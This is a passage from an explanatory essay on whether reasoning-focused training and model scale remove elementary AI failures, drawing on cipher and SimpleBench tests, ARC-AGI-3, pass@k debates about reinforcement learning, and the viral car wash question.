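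Models change their plans less often than the frequent "wait" in these transcripts suggests. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) counted a change only if the model both signalled it in words and materially revised its plan. By that standard, R1 changed its plan in about 5% of its solutions to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and those solutions were usually less accurate than the rest. The lower accuracy doesn't show that changing plans hurts, because a model has more reason to do so on problems it finds hard. But plan changes are too rare to explain most of R1's success. Rechecking a step without changing the plan may matter more, and the paper's definition doesn't count it.

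He and colleagues provide more direct evidence that models use what they write. On MATH-500 and AIME, another mathematics competition, erasing the chain lowered the accuracy of open-weight reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the chain's sentences did no harm, but shuffling its tokens was as damaging as erasing it. A finished chain usually contains the answer, and the model can find it even if the sentences are out of order. The same pattern appeared in models trained by reinforcement learning with random rewards, so a model's dependence on its chain is not evidence that the reward taught it to reason.

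### Likely and unlikely answers

If elementary failures come from models' tendency to predict likely text, reasoning-focused training ought to weaken that tendency. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, using o1-preview, the first version of o1 that OpenAI released. A year earlier, the team had shown that models such as GPT-4 handle simple text manipulations better when the right answer is likely text.

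One of their tasks is a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "dog" becomes "eph". The rule determines the answer, so it should not matter whether the decoded message is an ordinary sentence or an odd one. Yet o1-preview correctly decoded 92% of the messages that were most probable as English text and 47% of the least probable. It also did better on likely text when it decoded Pig Latin, reversed a list of words, or swapped certain words with their neighbours. On all four tasks, it tended to write more reasoning when the answer was unlikely.

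The gains were clearest on unusual versions of familiar tasks. When McCoy and colleagues asked for an acronym made from the second letter of each word, o1-preview was right 99.9% of the time, against 100% for the usual first letters. Each of the five earlier models did much worse on the unusual version of at least some tasks. Because o1-preview's scores were nearly perfect, the team made two of the tasks harder to check for a remaining difference. When all the words to be sorted began with "i", o1-preview did substantially better at sorting them alphabetically than in reverse. The other task was to decode messages whose letters had been shifted by 13 places, which is common online, or by 12, which is rare. o1-preview did equally well with both shifts on the most probable messages, but worse with the rare shift on the others.

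McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The model still produces its reasoning by predicting tokens, so the steps may be biased toward likely text. Or the model may favour a line of reasoning because it leads to a plausible-looking answer.

Later cipher tests fit the second explanation. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) finds that a model can solve shift ciphers by writing out every letter substitution, much as it can count letters by spelling. DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model, did write out the substitutions, but they often treated the result as suspect because it "does not make sense in English". Checking made things worse here because the models checked whether the answer looked plausible instead of whether they had followed the rule. *CipherBank* (2025) also reports that all the models it examined made many mistakes decoding names under two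 of its ciphers. Names are hard to guess from context, so a model has to rely on the rule.

These tests cover models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may well score higher. Still, the tests show that reasoning-focused training can greatly improve accuracy without removing models' preference for likely text. That preference may also be why models overlook small edits to famous puzzles.

### Progress on SimpleBench

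Ciphers test whether a model can follow a rule. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* describes a test closer to everyday reasoning, with trick questions and questions about space, time and social situations. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, it has 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each, so guessing would score about 17%. The reported score is a model's average accuracy over five attempts at every question. The questions are private, so they are less likely to have appeared in training data.

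The human baseline on SimpleBench is 83.7%, from only nine people, who answered some of the questions. An earlier SimpleBench baseline was over 90%. o1-preview scored 41.7%, and by November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 76.4%. A 2026 version of SimpleBench's page lists Claude Fable as the top model, at 81.9%. With so few people in the baseline, the remaining 1.8-point gap is too small to tell whether people are still ahead.

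The November 2025 leaderboard includes three pairs of closely related models that help to separate reasoning from other improvements:

| Ordinary version | Score | Reasoning version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 44.9% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 18.9% | DeepSeek R1 | 30.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 26.3% | Kimi K2 Thinking | 39.6% |

On SimpleBench, R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 12 and 13 points higher than their ordinary counterparts. DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base model as V3, so R1's gain is fairly good evidence for reasoning-focused training. But an updated V3 from March 2025 scored 27.2%, which closes most of the gap with R1. Thinking raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by only 1.5 points, or about three questions. Both Claude scores come from a model that had already had reasoning-focused training, and SimpleBench prompts models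 in ordinary mode to think step by step, so the comparison only shows the effect of additional written reasoning.

Other scores on the leaderboard suggest that size, or at least broad knowledge, still matters. OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini scored 18.1% and 22.8%, while GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model without reasoning-focused training, scored 34.5%. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also lacked extended thinking, came within 0.3 points of o1-preview. A model trained extensively on mathematics and code may still lack the everyday knowledge needed to answer a question about a melting ice cube or an awkward dinner.

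SimpleBench's standard prompt also includes a statement that the model always picks "the most realistic answer". This is a useful hint on a test full of trick questions, but people rarely include it when they ask a chatbot for advice.

### The same model with thinking on and off

When the same model is tested with and without thinking, the gain on easy questions varies. Thinking added 1.5 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SimpleBench and about 3 points for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on Tang's commonsense questions. The gains were much larger on questions about sentence structure.

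*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tests comprehension of sentences with nested clauses, like its title. At the sixth level of complexity, turning thinking on raised Claude's score on hard questions from 18.0% to 58.8% for plausible sentences and from 15.6% to 60.8% for implausible ones. People also lose track of deeply nested sentences, so the simplest level is closer to elementary reasoning. At that level, Claude's score on hard questions about plausible sentences rose from 44.5% to 73.3%, while the easy questions left almost no room for improvement. But its scores on medium questions fell from 95.7% to 94.2% for plausible sentences and from 95.0% to 82.5% for implausible ones.

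A model can't answer questions about implausible sentences by guessing what usually happens. At the sixth level, thinking raised Claude's score on easy questions by 48.9 points for implausible sentences and 13.7 points for plausible ones, so Claude seems to have relied less on plausibility and more on grammar. Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on plausible sentences, so this effect may be specific to Claude.

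The difference between these tests roughly fits the theory of added computation. To work out who chased whom in a nested sentence, a model must track several relations, and writing them down helps. A trick question may depend on one unstated fact, and extra steps help only if one of them brings up that fact.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues found a similar divide in 18 models from leading developers in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). They wrote 544 elementary questions, some with images, in groups of four related versions. Extra reasoning helped much more on text and symbolic tasks than on visual ones, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer correctly across repeated runs and all the related versions. Each group started from a question that at least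 one of five models had missed in testing, so the exam concentrates on known weaknesses.

A comparison across models also favours reasoning training over size. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) analysed 19 open models and found that the type of training accounted for 86% of the variation in their success, and that adding model size raised this only to 89%. However, models that neither had reasoning training nor wrote out steps spontaneously had to answer in a single token, so the type of training also reflects whether a model could write anything before answering.

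### From below 1% to GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The steepest recent rise came on a test of unfamiliar puzzles. ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, designs its ARC-AGI tests around tasks that people can solve without specialist knowledge. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 used static puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on whether the player succeeds and how many actions it needs.

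People could solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, an interactive reasoning benchmark. When it launched, the best score among leading models was 0.50%, achieved by Claude Opus 4.6, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7%, and 99.9% with a custom adapter.

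The results differ because ARC Prize ran the model in two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories. Only the Standard score is comparable with those of other developers' models. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning Astra did:

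| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the Standard harness, Astra did much better as reasoning effort rose from the low setting, but a little reasoning was worse than none. ARC Prize does not explain why. The whole run cost about $26,000 at maximum effort and about $50,000 with no reasoning, perhaps because a model that plans better wastes fewer moves. With the Provider Adapter, effort made almost no difference. Astra gained more from keeping its earlier work than from thinking longer about each move.

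These games are weaker evidence about elementary failures than their simplicity suggests, because they reward exploration over many turns, while a model asked about a car wash gives only one reply. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and it does not regard Astra's result as proof of general intelligence.

The whole rise can't be credited to reasoning-focused training, either. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 35.2% in the Standard harness, about 70 times the best launch score, which Claude Opus 4.6 had achieved at its maximum effort. Longer reasoning before answering can't explain that part of the gain. Reinforcement learning may have changed Astra's parameters in ways that help even when it does not reason at length, but better data or a larger model may also explain the gain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of work on pretraining,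 reinforcement learning and alignment, and OpenAI has not published a version trained without one of them.

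## The case that neither is enough

Some researchers expect elementary failures to persist despite larger models and reasoning-focused training, but they disagree about why, and their explanations don't depend on one another. Some think that models match familiar patterns without learning general procedures. Others think that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, or that it can't improve everyday judgement because no program can check the answers. Others think that training on text and rewards leaves out something that people have.

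### Familiar patterns and general procedures

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks, the kind of program behind language models, do well on cases close to their training examples and poorly on cases further away. If he is right, a model can answer thousands of questions correctly without having learned a procedure that works for every question of that kind.

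Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in *Faith and Fate*, using tasks with a fixed procedure, such as multiplying whole numbers and solving logic puzzles about who lives in which house. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell to near zero as the numbers grew. Lack of practice might explain that, so the team trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions. It became almost perfect on new questions of the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones, whereas a person who has learned long multiplication on three-digit numbers can usually manage five digits, if slowly. Training it on every intermediate step did not help with the larger numbers, and neither did training it long after its accuracy had levelled off, which cost $50,000 for the version without steps.

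Dziri and colleagues also worked out which shortcuts were available. For each digit of the answer, they calculated how much of the uncertainty about it disappears when one looks at only part of the question:

RelativeIG(Y, X) = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

Y is the digit, X is the part of the question, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains after seeing X. This is the same ratio as Majumdar's reliability ceiling, applied to part of the problem. The last digit of 473 × 527 is 1 because 3 × 7 = 21, so the two final digits alone give a ratio of 1. A model can get that digit right while ignoring the other digits, and the models' partly correct answers did follow such shortcuts.

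In multiplication, there is no easy shortcut to the middle digits of the answer. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* explains that the process requires storing partial products and adding them up at the end. The larger the numbers, the less likely a model is to have seen the same problem before.

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a GPT small enough to show how a gap of this kind arises. The task was the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia wrote each solution as a line of tokens, with 16 for the starting board, one for each tile moved, and a full stop at the end. The model learned only by predicting the next token in a million solutions that a conventional algorithm had produced from random boards.

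The model solved all but two of 3,000 new random boards. It can't have memorised the solutions, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements. Bhatia then gave it a board one move from the solution. The model made a few moves, then failed by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

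The cause was the training data. Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million of them would probably include none. The training data contained the winning move a million times, but always at the end of a solution and almost certainly never as the first move.

Something similar may happen with questions that are too obvious to ask. People often write about whether to walk or drive a short distance, but they rarely need to write that a car has to be at the car wash. Still, commercial models learn from far more varied text than Bhatia's model did, and most can write out their reasoning, which it could not. Adding some easy boards to that model's training data would also probably have fixed its problem.

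*Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* lists a sliding puzzle among the failures of models from early 2025. It grants that models would have no difficulty with such tasks after training on them, but objects that all their other training should already have been enough for tasks this simple. If that training wasn't enough, developers can fix the failures people have noticed, but new ones will keep appearing.

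The best reply is that the way a model practises affects how well it generalises. Dziri's team trained GPT-3 to imitate answers and worked solutions. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead used reinforcement learning on small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The models practised only single operations in unfamiliar notations, such as adding two moves along a line when the distances are in base 7 and letters replace the digits. The test required them to chain two to five operations. The trained models solved 22.6% of the tasks that the original models had failed in all 128 attempts, with an average success rate of about 60% on those tasks. They combined steps they had practised only separately, which Dziri's team had found models failed to do.

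Five-step chains are short, and these models' pretraining data already included plenty of multi-step reasoning. McCoy and colleagues' cipher tests of o1-preview also show that a reasoning model can learn a procedure and still be influenced by how familiar a problem looks. Pattern matching explains well where the gaps appear, but the evidence no longer supports the stronger claim that models cannot learn procedures that carry over to longer problems.

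### More dependable or more capable

A model that scores higher after reinforcement learning may have learned something new, or it may only give more often the right answers that it used to give occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these possibilities with pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is:

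pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model is right 5% of the time. Its pass@100 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. Training that lifts its success rate to 90% makes a huge difference to anyone who asks once, but pass@100 can rise by only 0.6 points. If the same training also makes the model give up on another problem that it used to solve 3% of the time, the averages move in opposite directions:

| | One try, before | One try, after | 100 tries, before | 100 tries, after |
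|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 5% | 90% | 99.4% | about 100% |
| Problem B | 3% | 0% | 95.2% | 0% |
| Average | 4% | 45% | 97.3% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one try, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 tries. In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning raised single-try accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved within 256 tries fell.

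Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, so the team read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. The base model produced at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 grade-school problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. Programming offers a stronger check, because guessing almost never passes a full set of tests, and the same crossover appeared there. Unlike reinforcement learning, training on a stronger model's written reasoning raised the score at every number of tries. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning, as then practised, stays within the base model's limits, while training on a stronger model's reasoning can extend them.

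*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by looking inside a model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changed the probabilities of the model's outputs but did not reshape its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

#### What later experiments found

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the crossover but interpret it differently. On a set of competition problems, a standard method raised their 7-billion-parameter model's single-try score from 64.5% to 77.5% and lowered its pass@256 from 96.2% to 93.0%. They attribute the decline to continued training on problems the model can already solve. The model typically tries each problem eight times. If one try succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at almost exactly 100%.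 Further training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it keeps narrowing the range of solutions the model produces. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, single-try accuracy on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues followed individual problems and found that some the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training. A larger number went from solvable to unsolvable, which hid the gains in the average. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight tries, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests.

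Some of the newly solved problems may have been within the model's reach all along, even if it had "never solved" them before. A model with a 0.2% chance of success per try has about a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. The same applies to the result from Wang and colleagues, which they explain by multiplication. If each of five steps succeeds 30% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of the time, and raising each step to 70% lifts that to 16.8%. But a model with a 0.24% success rate would still have about a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 tries. Whether the improvement counts as a new ability or a more dependable one therefore depends partly on how many tries the researchers allowed.

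Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, offer a more practical way past the limit. They point out that common training methods score each answer relative to the average of its group. If every answer to a problem is wrong, all the scores equal the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. In each of three rounds, they therefore gave the model worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of its ability, then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

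A teacher supplied those solutions, so the result is compatible with Yue's conclusion. ProRL, a project that continued reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, challenges that conclusion more directly. Cai and colleagues describe work of this kind as evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can extend what a model can solve. Yue's team had left open whether a model trained for longer would eventually overtake its base model.

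#### Why dependability may be enough

This dispute matters less for elementary failures than it seems to. Someone who asks a chatbot a question normally sees one answer and has no program to pick the best of 100. A model that is right 5% of the time is useless to that person, even if its pass@100 is high. Many elementary failures occur on questions the model can already answer, like the sum that one of Zhou's models got wrong in words and right in symbols. Training that only made the model answer such questions reliably would remove most of these failures without adding any new ability.

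To remove elementary failures, reasoning-focused training would have to make models very dependable, since a model that is right 90% of the time still gives one person in ten a wrong answer. The training would also have to cover the questions models get wrong, and it can make them worse at others. In Wang's experiments, the Llama and Gemma models improved on operations they had been bad at but got noticeably worse at some they had already mastered, while Qwen lost little. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting which problems a model could solve before training but not afterwards, as well as its final score. This would help with easy questions too, because a higher average can hide new mistakes on them.

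Yue's team has good evidence about the models and training runs they studied. It does not establish that reinforcement learning can never add abilities, and even if it never could, elementary failures would not necessarily remain.

### Tasks that a program can check

Karpathy attributes the unevenness to what developers can reward. They can train a model almost without limit on code and arithmetic because a program can check the answers, but nobody has an equally good automatic test for writing or business advice. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* quotes his remark that OpenAI's free voice mode "will fumble the dumbest questions" while its top paid coding model spends an hour restructuring an entire code base.

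The voice mode and the coding model are different products, and Karpathy himself calls the voice mode "slightly orphaned". Some of the difference between them therefore comes from comparing a neglected model with a current one. A fairer comparison would give the same model both kinds of task.

The argument also fits elementary failures less well than writing or advice. By definition, an elementary question has an answer that most people would recognise as right, and a program can check "drive" against "walk" as easily as it can check a sum. But developers lack a supply of such questions. A program can generate a million sums, but each question like the one about the car wash depends on a different unstated condition, which somebody has to think of. Kelly and colleagues wrote only 544 questions for *Humanity's First Exam*, a small number for training a model.

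In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue that some brain functions, including common-sense reasoning, shape what people do but are hard to infer from behaviour alone. A driver who takes the car to the car wash leaves no record of having considered walking and rejected it, so a model trained on that record learns from the decision without the reasoning behind it. They also present evidence that current benchmarks concentrate on abilities that AI systems have already mastered, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. They propose that this missing information explains the failures, but they have not yet shown that supplying it would fix them.

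If training on checkable tasks also improved everyday judgement, the shortage of everyday questions would matter less. The SimpleBench scores are mixed evidence for this. Reasoning-focused training seemed to help DeepSeek's model, but OpenAI's small reasoning models still scored below GPT-4.5. A better experiment would be to train a model only on mathematics and code, then compare it with its base model on everyday questions. Without that experiment, it is reasonable to conclude that some of the benefit carries over, but not enough to make models as dependable on everyday questions as they are on arithmetic.

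If Karpathy is right, developers can fix each kind of everyday mistake once they have enough questions about it, but they would have to keep finding new kinds.

### World models and formal knowledge

The broadest objection is that no amount of text or reward will supply what models lack. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that "a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". In LeCun's view, the missing part is a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they change that lets a system predict what an action will do. A system with a good world model would predict that someone who walks to the car wash will arrive without a car to wash.

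Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes a related argument in The Yale Review. People are curious, actively seek information and constantly intervene in the world. They also have bodies and a sense of themselves and others, and most care deeply about the consequences of their actions. Language models, by contrast, learn by predicting text that others have written. Mitchell accepts that text at this scale contains an enormous amount of information about the physical and social worlds. But she concludes that if language models have built world models from it, their strange and inconsistent errors show that those world models differ from ours.

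Ilya Sutskever gave the best-known reply in 2023, when he argued that a network trained to predict text accurately has to learn about the things the text describes, including people and their motives, and so learns a world model. By late 2025 he was also saying that models generalise much worse than people. These views are compatible, because a model can represent part of the world well but fail to use that representation in a new setting.

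Bhatia's puzzle model receives only the starting board and the list of moves so far, so it presumably needs some internal record of where the tiles are to keep choosing legal moves through an 88-move solution. Yet it failed on a board that was one move from the solution. The long solutions support Sutskever's view that prediction can produce something like a world model, and the failures on easy boards support Mitchell's view that such a model is unlike ours.

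For everyday failures, the most relevant evidence is that the models Wu and colleagues tested could often state an obstacle they had mentioned and then disregarded. In those cases, text had supplied the fact but the model failed to act on it, so a body or a camera would not obviously have helped. The world-model argument is stronger for questions about space and movement, where people draw on experience they seldom put into words.

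Chaudhri (2026) argues that models lack explicit formal knowledge, meaning facts and rules that a program can apply exactly. Such knowledge would prevent some failures. For example, a short program that counts letters will never miscount the r's in "strawberry". But a person or system still has to translate an ordinary question into formal terms, and the rules have to include the relevant condition. If nobody has written a rule that washing a car requires the car to be there, the program will miss that requirement too. Formal knowledge helps more when a model carries out a known procedure badly than when it doesn't notice which facts matter.

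Chaudhri also claims that continued mistakes are mathematically certain. This is true in one sense. If a model has the same probability ε of a mistake on every question, the chance of at least one mistake in n questions is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches 100% as n grows, however small ε is. But the number of questions this takes depends on ε. With an error rate of one in ten, a mistake becomes 99% likely after 44 questions, and with one in a million, after about 4.6 million. Mistakes are "certain" in both cases, but most users of the second model would never see one.

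The error rate on a given question may even be zero. A language model assigns some probability to every token, so software that picks tokens at random according to those probabilities could produce any wrong answer. But software can also take the most probable token each time, as Bhatia's does. The model then always gives the same answer to the same question, and if that answer is right, the error rate on that question is zero. Models will very probably still get some questions wrong, but so will people. Researchers have to measure how often models fail on easy questions, because they can't derive it from the models' use of probabilities.

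### The critics' record

Confident predictions about AI, including optimistic ones, have often failed. Mitchell recalls Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists. Critics also have a mixed record, and their broadest claims have held up worst.

Dziri and colleagues suggested in 2023 that transformers might be inherently limited on complex multi-step tasks, and that having a model write out its steps could not solve the problem because it would still choose one word at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs show that written steps remove the limit in principle. In 2025, AI systems solved five of six olympiad problems, which require long chains of dependent steps. Dziri and colleagues' narrower finding, that GPT-3 did not learn multiplication in a way that extended to larger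 numbers, still holds for that model and training.

*Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* doubted that this kind of architecture could handle "any kind of novel reasoning". GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions, is hard to reconcile with so general a doubt, though games with fixed rules are only one kind of novelty. Yue and colleagues claimed that models trained with the methods of early 2025 stay within the limits of their base models. Chen's and Cai's teams both reproduced this with ordinary training, so it still describes the usual result, but there are now apparent exceptions to it as a strict limit.

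LeCun and Browning's prediction is difficult to test because leading models no longer learn from language alone. Many also train on images, and most receive rewards for correct answers. If one of them came close to human intelligence, LeCun and Browning could fairly say that their prediction was only about models trained on language alone.

The claims that have held up best are about how uneven models' abilities are. Mitchell wrote in June 2026 that models' unhumanlike failures had not gone away as the models progressed. *Humanity's First Exam* supports her, since even the best models did noticeably worse when they had to answer a question correctly on repeated attempts and in every related version. Sutskever's remark that models generalise worse than people has not been overturned either, though it concerns how far learning carries over, which is harder to measure than performance on a test.

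## The case that many reported failures come from the question or the settings

Some people think many of the reported failures come from ambiguous questions, weak default models, thinking modes left off, or single unlucky runs, while defenders and critics of the two remedies mostly treat the failures as facts about the models. In IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, the IBM scientist Chris Hay describes the models that fail as "typically either the smaller models or the ones with 'thinking' switched off". If he is right, users could avoid many elementary failures by changing a setting.

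### Strawberries, decimals and GPT-5

The "strawberry" error became famous in 2024, when most chatbots had no reasoning-focused training and answered without spelling out the word. Karpathy's example, which asks whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, dates from July that year. The question is somewhat ambiguous, because version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9, and such sequences are common in text. But someone who asks which number is bigger usually means the decimals.

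When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, users again reported miscounted letters, even though the model had received reasoning-focused training. These reports do not by themselves show that the training failed. IBM notes that ChatGPT lets users choose between automatic, instant and longer-thinking settings, and a screenshot labelled "GPT-5" does not show how much reasoning preceded the answer.

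Later models do well on letter counting when they can reason before answering. *GPT vs Opus frontier model reasoning benchmark report* (2026), a homemade test from May 2026, includes letter counting among its 94 short trick prompts. Its author ran GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 once each and GPT-5.5 at three levels of effort, and no run missed a letter-counting prompt. All runs used at least medium effort, so the result doesn't cover quick modes. The comparison of 9.11 and 9.9 is so widely published that a correct answer from a current model would prove little.

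### The car wash test

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, traces the car wash question to a post on the social network Mastodon. The poster had asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash his car, and Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking. 柯 (2026), in *洗車場距離50公尺「開車去還走路去」？*, reported on the Taiwanese news site ETtoday on 13 February 2026 that a local influencer had received "walk" from ChatGPT and "drive" from Gemini. Some readers replied that ChatGPT had answered them correctly. These accounts give the product names but not the models or settings used.

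Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, describes a larger test by Opper, a company that sells access to many developers' models through one interface. Opper sent each model the question without any standing instructions, required it to choose "drive" or "walk", and provided a field for its reasoning. On a single run, 11 of the 53 models chose "drive". Opper then ran every model ten more times:

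| Correct runs out of 10 | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite) |
| 8 | 2 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning |
| 7 | 1 | GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | GLM-4.7 (6), Kimi K2.5 (5), Gemini 2.5 Pro (4), Kimi K2 Thinking (2) |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, every Llama and Mistral model |

Models were right in 106 of the 530 repeated runs, or 20%, almost the same as the 21% on the single run. One run per model was therefore a good guide to the group's overall accuracy but a poor guide to that of some individual models. Perplexity's Sonar was right the first time and wrong in all ten repeats, while GLM-4.7 was wrong the first time and right in six of the repeats. Sonar also gave a poor reason for its one correct answer, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing food pollutes more than driving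 50 metres.

Ten runs are still too few to estimate a model's success rate precisely. A model that is right 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row, so Wunderlich's statement that 33 models never get the question right is too strong. A model that is right 74% of the time has the same chance of getting all ten right.

Opper used each provider's default settings, so its "GPT-5.2" results are for GPT-5.2 with its default amount of reasoning. Hay's explanation fits some but not all of the scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model from an older generation, was right every time, while Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, was right twice.

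Opper also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells tools that add context to a model's input, and the article recommends adding context to prevent such errors. This calls for more caution about the advice than about the scores, because Opper published the data from every run and anyone can repeat the question.

### Whether the question is ambiguous

Opper had the survey company Rapidata put the same question and the same two options to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich writes that this beats 48 of the 53 models, but in Opper's table the number is 46, since seven models scored higher. The 46 include GPT-5, which scored seven out of ten, too close to the human figure to count as worse.

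More than a quarter of people get this question wrong, so it only just meets the definition of elementary. Some respondents may not have read it carefully. If those respondents answered at random and everyone else chose "drive", 57% of respondents would need to have been careless to explain the error rate. The share could be smaller if careless readers tended to choose "walk" because the distance is short.

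Others may have understood the question but wondered why someone would ask it. People normally assume that a question is sincere, and nobody who needs to take a car somewhere seriously considers leaving it at home. A cooperative listener might therefore conclude that the car is already at the car wash, or that the speaker only wants to buy soap. In conversation, the listener could ask what the speaker meant, but the forced-choice format prevented both people and models from doing so.

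This defence is reasonable for the people who chose "walk", but it works less well for the models, whose written reasons show how they read the question. According to Wunderlich, the wrong answers all argued that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel, and none argued that the car was already there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that an automatic wash might require driving the car in, but still chose "walk".

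Telling models where the car is has had mixed results. One user reported that GPT-5.2 changed its answer to "drive" after he added that the car was at home. But when Jo told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user's Honda Civic was parked in the driveway, it recommended driving in only 6 of 20 runs. The error isn't limited to one phrasing either. In *The Model Says Walk* (2026), six of the seven models preferred walking under all six phrasings of the car wash question. Ambiguity may explain some individual answers, but it doesn't explain why so many models compared distances and fuel costs without accounting for the need to bring the car.

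### One model under different settings

Itamar Golan, a technology entrepreneur, ran the question once in each of two modes of GPT-5.2. The Thinking version chose "drive" and the Instant version chose "walk". Christopher Horrocks, in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, made the same comparison in May 2026 through the consumer versions of the chatbots. He found that GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all failed with thinking off, and that all but GPT-5.4 passed with it on. The reported results for GPT-5.2 alone include both answers:

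| How GPT-5.2 ran | Answer |
|---|---|
| Through Opper's interface, default settings, ten runs | Walk every time |
| Instant mode, one run | Walk |
| Thinking mode, one run | Drive |
| ChatGPT Plus, thinking off | Walk |
| ChatGPT Plus, thinking on | Drive |
| Microsoft Copilot, thinking off, with an instruction to use only its own reasoning | Drive |
| High reasoning effort, as one user reported | Walk |
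| An undated Opper poll of six models | Drive |

The wording varied slightly, and apart from Opper's ten runs these are mostly single answers. They still suggest that the claim "GPT-5.2 fails the car wash test" is too incomplete to check. Horrocks attributes the change in the Copilot result mainly to Microsoft's product, but he had also added an instruction to rely on reasoning, which may have been enough to change the answer.

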